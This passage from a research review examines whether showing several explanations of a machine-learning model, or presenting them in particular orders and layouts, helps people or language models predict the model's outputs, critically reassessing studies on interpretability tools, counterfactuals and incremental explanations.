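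They turned these experiments into true and false claims about whether an edit would change a behaviour. Stronger language models then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some could also use one of three tools for interpreting the studied model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features.

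The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
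| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues used another language model to examine the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 claims in which the edit mattered. Examining the explanations directly gives much better evidence that the useful information was missing than the predictors' failure does, because that failure could have had many causes.

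Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour in prose. They gave these explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Whether an explanation helps a reader depends partly on how well the reader predicts without it. Suppose an explanation suggests the right answer 70% of the time, and the reader always follows it. A reader who would otherwise score 55% gains 15 percentage points, while one who would otherwise score 80% loses 10. To estimate how an explanation will affect people, an experimenter therefore needs a program that predicts about as well as people do when neither has the explanation.

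### Predicting the output without using the explanation

A language model may also ignore the explanation and work out the answer for itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They asked four language models with up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of classifiers for texts such as film reviews, news articles and professional biographies. The explanations were concepts that a classifier had learned, scores for individual words, or written rationales. Explanations only slightly improved the predictions of three of the four language models.

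The main control was a prompt that contained only the task and the class names, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. Language models given this prompt still predicted the classifier's outputs correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the test items, so a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of its errors. The language models seem to have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier by doing the task themselves.

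Adding explanations also left most individual predictions unchanged. On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time, whatever the prompt contained. The prompts with worked examples mostly led to the same predictions as each other, including one that combined a global explanation of the classifier's concepts with local explanations of example outputs.

A program that ignores explanations won't predict any better when given several, however informative they are. But Poché and colleagues don't claim to have proved that their language models ignored the explanations. Similar predictions could also mean that the explanations contained little of use. Explanations made the clearest difference with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a language model can't rely as much on solving the task directly.

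An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that the program had to learn what "Class 0" and "Class 1" mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that this creates a different shortcut. They wrote a dummy explanation that gave the real name of each hidden label, such as "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier worked. It outperformed every genuine concept explanation they tested.

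Experimenters can expose some of these problems by shuffling the explanations, so that each case gets one that belongs to a different case. If the program gains just as much, the gain didn't come from information about the particular case. Colin and colleagues used a similar control with people, showing them maps unrelated to the network. Experimenters can also shuffle only among cases with the same output, which preserves any hint about the output while removing most other information about the case. If the gain remains, it probably comes from that hint.

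To test a combination, the experimenter can keep the first explanation and shuffle only the second, which leaves the display's formats unchanged and its length about the same. If accuracy doesn't fall, the program was not using anything specific in the second explanation. If accuracy is also lower than with the first explanation alone, having more to read may be enough to reduce it.

### Why a program's gain may not carry over to people

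Even with good controls, a program may use an explanation in ways that people can't. Chen and colleagues' agents received LIME weights as numbers in fixed positions, so they never had to interpret a display, remember what a colour meant, or cope with a cluttered screen.

Extra training explains only part of the difference. After four examples, the agent with LIME was right 92.9% of the time about whether a model's output would rise, while people were right 69.4% of the time after 15 practice items. Programs can also pick up statistical patterns that people don't notice, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues' program did when it predicted a network's failures from heatmaps that hadn't helped people.

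Unlike people, language models have also read enormous amounts of text and can easily process a long chain of reasoning. The gains of 18 to 24 points for GPT-5-mini are far larger than the two points that Hong and Roth's volunteers gained from GPT-4's explanations. The experiments used different questions and models, so the gap doesn't directly measure how people and programs differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that people would gain as much as GPT-5-mini.

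A fair comparison would give people and the program the same cases, the same number of practice examples and the same explanations, both separately and combined. If the program predicted better with the combination than with any single explanation, the combination would be worth testing on people, perhaps with a clearer display. Only people's own predictions could show whether it helped them.

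## Whether order, selection and grouping make several explanations usable

People may miss useful information in a set of explanations because of how a designer presents it. A designer with eight explanations of a classifier could show them one at a time instead of all on one screen, choose the next one according to the reader's mistakes, or rewrite them so that they share the same numbers and leave less to remember.

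If ordering, selecting or grouping explanations helped people predict a model better, combinations such as Hase and Bansal's Composite might be failing because of their presentation, not because four explanations are too many or contain too little information. Testing this requires changing the presentation while keeping the content the same. Six studies since 2020 have tried new presentations on people, but most also changed the content, and none showed that people predicted a model better than with the same explanations all on one screen.

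### Choosing the next explanation from a person's mistakes

Yeung and colleagues designed their program to order explanations so that each person gets the information they lack. After each round, it explains the kind of case the person predicts worst, using either saliency maps or prototypes, whichever they have found more satisfying. For example, someone who keeps wrongly predicting the classifier's output for sun symbols that it mistakes for moons would next see an explanation based on three such suns. They then predict the classifier's outputs for the same twelve images again, and are never shown those outputs.

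The researchers describe this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program chooses explanations to maximise

score in the next round + γ × expected score in later rounds

The program used a fixed rule with γ set to 0, so it accounted for only the next round. A program that planned ahead might first show an explanation that helps little by itself but makes a later one easier to understand.

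In total, 488 people took part, though not all finished. One experiment used only saliency maps, another used only prototypes, and a third used both. In each experiment, the program chose explanations for some people, while others received random ones from the same set.

Scores rose at first in every group. They then levelled off in the two experiments with one type of explanation but kept rising in the experiment with both. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the two types may have provided complementary information, or that people may have received the type that suited them.

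The levelling off could simply be due to a lack of new explanations. Each single-type experiment had five rounds but only four explanations, one for each group of cases, so everyone saw at least one explanation twice. The experiment with both types had eight, so a person could see a new one in every round. Five independent random draws produce an average of 3.1 different explanations from a set of four, and 3.9 from a set of eight. Scores may have kept rising with both types because people saw more different explanations, not because the explanations were of two kinds. An experimenter could check this by adding four more prototype explanations, based on different images, to the prototype experiment.

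The contrast also compares people from separate experiments, so those who saw both types may have differed from the others. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors were high, and they report no significance test. If the 488 people had split evenly into six groups and all finished, each group would have had about 81. When someone guesses on twelve images, their score has a standard deviation of 1.7, and the change between two such scores has a standard deviation of 2.4. By this rough estimate, two groups' average improvements would have to differ by about three quarters of an image to be significantly different.

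Some people in the combined experiment may have seen almost only one type of explanation. If someone rates prototypes 4 on average and saliency maps 2, the program will keep choosing prototypes until the average for prototypes falls below 2. That person would benefit from getting their preferred type, not from seeing two types. Yeung and colleagues could have separated these effects by making the program alternate between types for some participants.

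The comparison within each experiment is more informative, because both groups drew on the same explanations. People scored consistently higher with the program's choices than with random ones in the prototype and combined experiments, but not in the saliency map experiment. This is weak evidence that selection matters. It doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse if they had seen all eight explanations.

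### A general rule with additions for unusual cases

Bo and colleagues tried to reduce what people have to remember by building the second explanation out of the first. They compare this to teaching physics, where students learn Newton's mechanics before learning how relativity changes it at very high speeds.

Their model was a random forest that predicted house prices in King County, in the United States. The explanation approximated it with multipliers for four features: bathrooms, living area, the grade of the house and its age. One set of multipliers, the base, applied to houses smaller than 2,500 square feet. Larger houses used the base plus a set of additions:

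price ≈ constant + Σ_r (w_r + L × Δw_r) × x_r

Here x_r is the value of a feature, w_r is its base multiplier and Δw_r is the addition. L is 1 for a large house and 0 for a small one, and the constant can have an addition too. In one of the displays, each thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a small house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a large one. The living area of a large, 3,000-square-foot house therefore contributes 3 × ($95,000 + $120,000) = $645,000. The fitting procedure penalises additions, which keeps many of them at or near zero, so the reader has fewer new numbers to deal with.

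Bo and colleagues compared this incremental explanation with three others. A global explanation used one set of multipliers for every house. A "subglobal" explanation split the houses at the same size cutoff as the incremental one but used unrelated sets of multipliers for large and small houses. A local explanation used LIME to fit new multipliers for each house. Each of the 160 participants saw only one type of explanation. For each of 30 houses, they predicted the model's price from the features alone, predicted it again with the explanation, and then saw the model's price.

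People who had learned from global explanations, which give a single general rule, predicted the model's prices less accurately than the other three groups together. Before they saw the explanation for a house, their average error was $270,000, compared with $173,000 for the other groups. With the explanation in view, the errors were $145,000 and $66,000. This second test is easier because the display also shows the explanation's own estimate of the model's price. For large houses without an explanation in view, people who had learned from incremental or subglobal explanations also did better than people who had learned from local ones.

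These results show that separate explanations for different kinds of cases can help. Comparing the incremental and subglobal explanations tests the effect of presentation, because both split the houses in the same way. People predicted the model equally well with both, but by a rough calculation from the published intervals, the study could have missed a difference of about $16,000 in either direction, a tenth of the average error.

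Incremental explanations seemed to save time. When no explanation was in view, people with incremental or global explanations took about 47 seconds per prediction, while people with subglobal or local ones took about 56. One student in an earlier interview study had expected incremental explanations to take longer, because their additions require an extra step of arithmetic.

The effect on memory was less clear. At the end, people tried to recall the numbers in the explanation. Those with incremental explanations recalled the constant more accurately than those with global or local explanations, by $456,000 on average, but not significantly more accurately than those with subglobal ones. The groups didn't differ significantly in recalling most of the multipliers.

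Penalising the additions made the incremental explanation slightly less accurate than the subglobal one. Its estimates differed from the model's prices by $54,000 on average, against $49,000 for the subglobal explanation. People did as well with it despite this, which counts slightly in favour of the incremental layout.

The experiment gives limited evidence about learning in stages. Each person saw a random selection of 30 houses, so it tested a layout rather than the effect of mastering the general rule before meeting the exceptions. The results also leave out 336 people who failed the screening questions, about two thirds of those who tried. They might have benefited most from an easier presentation, or might have found any set of multipliers too hard.

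### Using the same change to explain several cases

Counterfactual explanations can each show a different change, which a person studying many of them would see. For example, Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week instead of 43, Mary if she had worked 62 instead of 40, and Joe if he had worked 45 instead of 22. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people learn more when the explanations for similar cases use the same value, so that Tom, Mary and Joe would all have needed to work 50 hours. Two of the researchers also worked on the drink-driving app experiment.

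The idea came from dairy farmers trying out a program that predicts disease in cows. Farmers often see several similar animals with the same prediction, and in focus groups they said that one explanation shared by those animals would be more informative about the herd.

To find a shared change, the method starts with five similar cases that have the same output. It generates an ordinary counterfactual for each and identifies which features change most often. It then takes values of those features from real cases with the opposite output, substitutes them into all five cases, and keeps the values that flip the most outputs.

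The experiment used income records and a classifier that combined many small decision trees. The 207 participants guessed whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000, and after each guess they saw the classifier's answer with a counterfactual explanation. They then made 40 more guesses without feedback or explanations. Every explanation changed two features. In the participant groups with shared changes, the 40 explanations used only eight pairs of new values, one for each set of five similar people. One of these participant groups also read a hint that the person belonged to a set of people with similar characteristics.

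| | Separate changes | Shared changes | Shared changes with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the test | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Improvement from training to test | 1.9 points | 4.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .840). Test accuracy was 2.3 points higher with shared changes than with separate ones (95% interval about −1 to +5.5 points, calculated from the published averages). The best evidence for sharing is a 3-point advantage in improvement from training to test, which is about two standard errors. But the researchers' own test of whether the three groups improved by different amounts wasn't significant (p = .203).

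Warren and colleagues base their conclusion on a trend test, which found that accuracy increased across three groups, from separate changes to shared changes to shared changes with a hint (p = .013). But the group with the hint scored slightly lower on average than the group with shared changes alone. The test ranked the groups on each of the 40 questions, so it treats the questions as the sample and doesn't account for differences between participants. A few unusually good participants in one group could raise its rank on many questions.

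This experiment is also a poor measure of how well people predict the model. The researchers used only records that the classifier got right, so someone who was good at judging incomes could score 100% without learning anything about the classifier. People already scored about 80% during training, which left them little room to improve.

In an exploratory analysis, Warren and colleagues found that people did better during training when the five similar cases happened to appear close together. The correlations between spacing and accuracy were −0.43 for separate changes, −0.38 for shared changes and −0.69 for shared changes with a hint. The researchers recommend showing grouped cases in an unbroken sequence.

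That recommendation goes beyond the evidence. Each correlation is based on only eight sets of cases, too few for even −0.69 to reach the usual threshold for significance. The pattern could also arise whatever the explanations contain, because all five people in a set had the same correct answer and participants saw that answer after every guess. Someone who noticed that the next person resembled the last one could repeat the answer. This would explain why the pattern also appeared with separate changes.

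### Several counterfactuals for one case, or a range

A designer can also give several counterfactuals for a single case. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. One counterfactual shows that the model would have approved it if the applicant's income were higher, and another shows the same for a smaller debt. Either change is enough by itself, so the model rejected the applicant only because both problems were present. A reader who saw only the first counterfactual would not learn that the debt mattered too, so the second adds complementary information even though it is the same kind of explanation.

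*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people several counterfactuals with showing them one, in a laboratory study with 112 participants and a loan scenario. People who saw several scored higher on both objective understanding and satisfaction.

The researchers worried that several examples might confuse people who know little about machine learning or lending, so they also designed features to help users compare the examples. The statistical results support showing several examples, while the encouraging evidence on how the comparison features affect understanding came from a thematic analysis of people's written answers. This difference matters because the features change how people view the examples, whereas showing several examples instead of one also adds information.

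The study doesn't establish that several counterfactuals improve prediction, because objective understanding of an explanation differs from the ability to predict the model's output for a new applicant. In a thesis on such interfaces, Bove (2023) treats understanding and satisfaction as the two dimensions of how intelligible an explanation is.

A range is a more compact way to present many counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual might show that a model would value a house at €50,000 less if its living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual might give 90 to 100 square metres, so the reader learns that nearby values would also produce that valuation. In early 2025, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two by randomly assigning 236 people to interval counterfactuals, single-point counterfactuals, feature-importance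 scores, or no explanation. The model was a random forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features.

The experiment had three parts, and only the second measured how well people predicted the model:

- People saw 20 houses with the model's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Those with intervals were more accurate than those with no explanation (p < .05).
- For 20 more houses, people estimated both the true price and the model's price before seeing either. The groups didn't differ significantly on either estimate.
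- For 30 houses, people chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. Those with intervals chose the model more often than those with no explanation (p < .01), but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

People with intervals therefore made better use of the model's price when it was already on the screen, but they didn't become detectably better at predicting it. They may have estimated true prices more accurately in the first part because they stayed closer to the model's price, which would fit their greater reliance on the model in the third part.

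Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other explanations, but they also report that the explanation types didn't differ significantly from one another. In the first part, intervals reduced errors by 0.16 on the study's standardised scale and single points reduced them by 0.12 (p = .079). Only the effect of intervals was statistically significant, but the two effects are nearly the same size. The researchers didn't test a set of several single points, so the experiment can't show whether a range is easier to use than the separate examples it replaces.

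### Adding explanations one screen at a time

Data scientists often examine a model by asking one question after another. They might first ask which attributes raised a patient's predicted risk, then how the prediction would change if one of those attributes had a different value. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) propose rules for which kinds of explanation can usefully follow one another. A later version of the paper includes an experiment with 30 people, ranging from machine learning students to researchers on explanation methods.

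The participants checked the outputs of a random forest that predicted kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19. For each of 12 patients, they went through three screens:

1. A chart split the model's prediction into a contribution from each attribute.
2. A curve appeared beside the chart. It showed how the prediction would change if the most important attribute changed and everything else stayed the same.
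3. A second curve appeared, for another attribute, along with a second way of calculating the contributions.

The earlier explanations stayed on the screen, so by the end people could see four at once. General explanations of the model were also available throughout. On every screen, people said whether the model had classified the patient correctly. It had done so for half of the patients.

| | First screen | Third screen |
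|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| Answers of "definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Answers of "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

All three changes are statistically significant. Some of the gain in accuracy came from people answering "I don't know" less often, since that counted as wrong. Without those answers, accuracy still rose from about 60% on the first screen to 69% on the third.

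However, participants in this test could already see the model's output and had to judge whether it was right, so the test measured their decisions rather than their ability to predict the model. An explanation could help them notice an error without helping them predict the output for another patient. Nobody asked participants to use the curves for prediction, but the curves might well help with it, because they show the model's response to an edit, which the explanations of the "bittersweet" review did not.

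The choice of patients also favoured the full set of explanations. Three experts had seen all the explanations for 24 patients, and the researchers kept the 12 patients on whom the experts agreed most. Experts are more likely to agree when the full set makes the answer clear. Even so, people became less accurate about one of these patients after the second screen and about another after the third.

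Each participant also answered the same question three times. Some would probably have changed their minds after a second look at the first chart, and no group answered again without seeing anything new. Everyone went through the screens in the same order and couldn't choose what to see next. Baniecki and colleagues fixed the order so that they could measure changes at set points, but this meant they didn't test the interactive part of their proposal.

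Participants described both benefits and possible problems of adding explanations. Of the 19 people who described benefits, 18 mentioned having more information, 13 a better understanding of the model and 8 more certainty about their decisions. Of the 21 who described possible problems, 15 mentioned the risk of cognitive load and 7 the risk of losing sight of the most important factors. Four thought additional explanations could make people less certain.

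These comments don't conflict with the measured results, because people can find a display demanding and still make better judgments with it. The question covered potential problems as well as actual ones, so the answers don't show how many people felt overloaded during the task.

### The comparison with everything on one screen

Only a few of these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of presentation. The closest is Bo and colleagues' comparison of incremental and subglobal explanations, in which the incremental layout seemed to make people faster but not more accurate. Yeung and colleagues compared chosen explanations with random ones from the same set. No group in either experiment saw the whole set at once. The tree and weights for the wine classifier were interleaved, and no group saw them side by side. Research on teaching has tested layout directly by comparing text placed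 beside a diagram with the same text written into it.

A similar test could use the materials from the kidney experiment. One group would see the four explanations for each patient one screen at a time, a second would see all four from the start, and a third would see only the best single explanation. All three groups would have the same total reading time, and would then predict the model's output for the same patient with one blood value changed.

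The third group is necessary because showing the explanations in stages could recover the accuracy people lost when the screen was crowded, yet they might still predict the model's behaviour no better than with one curve alone.
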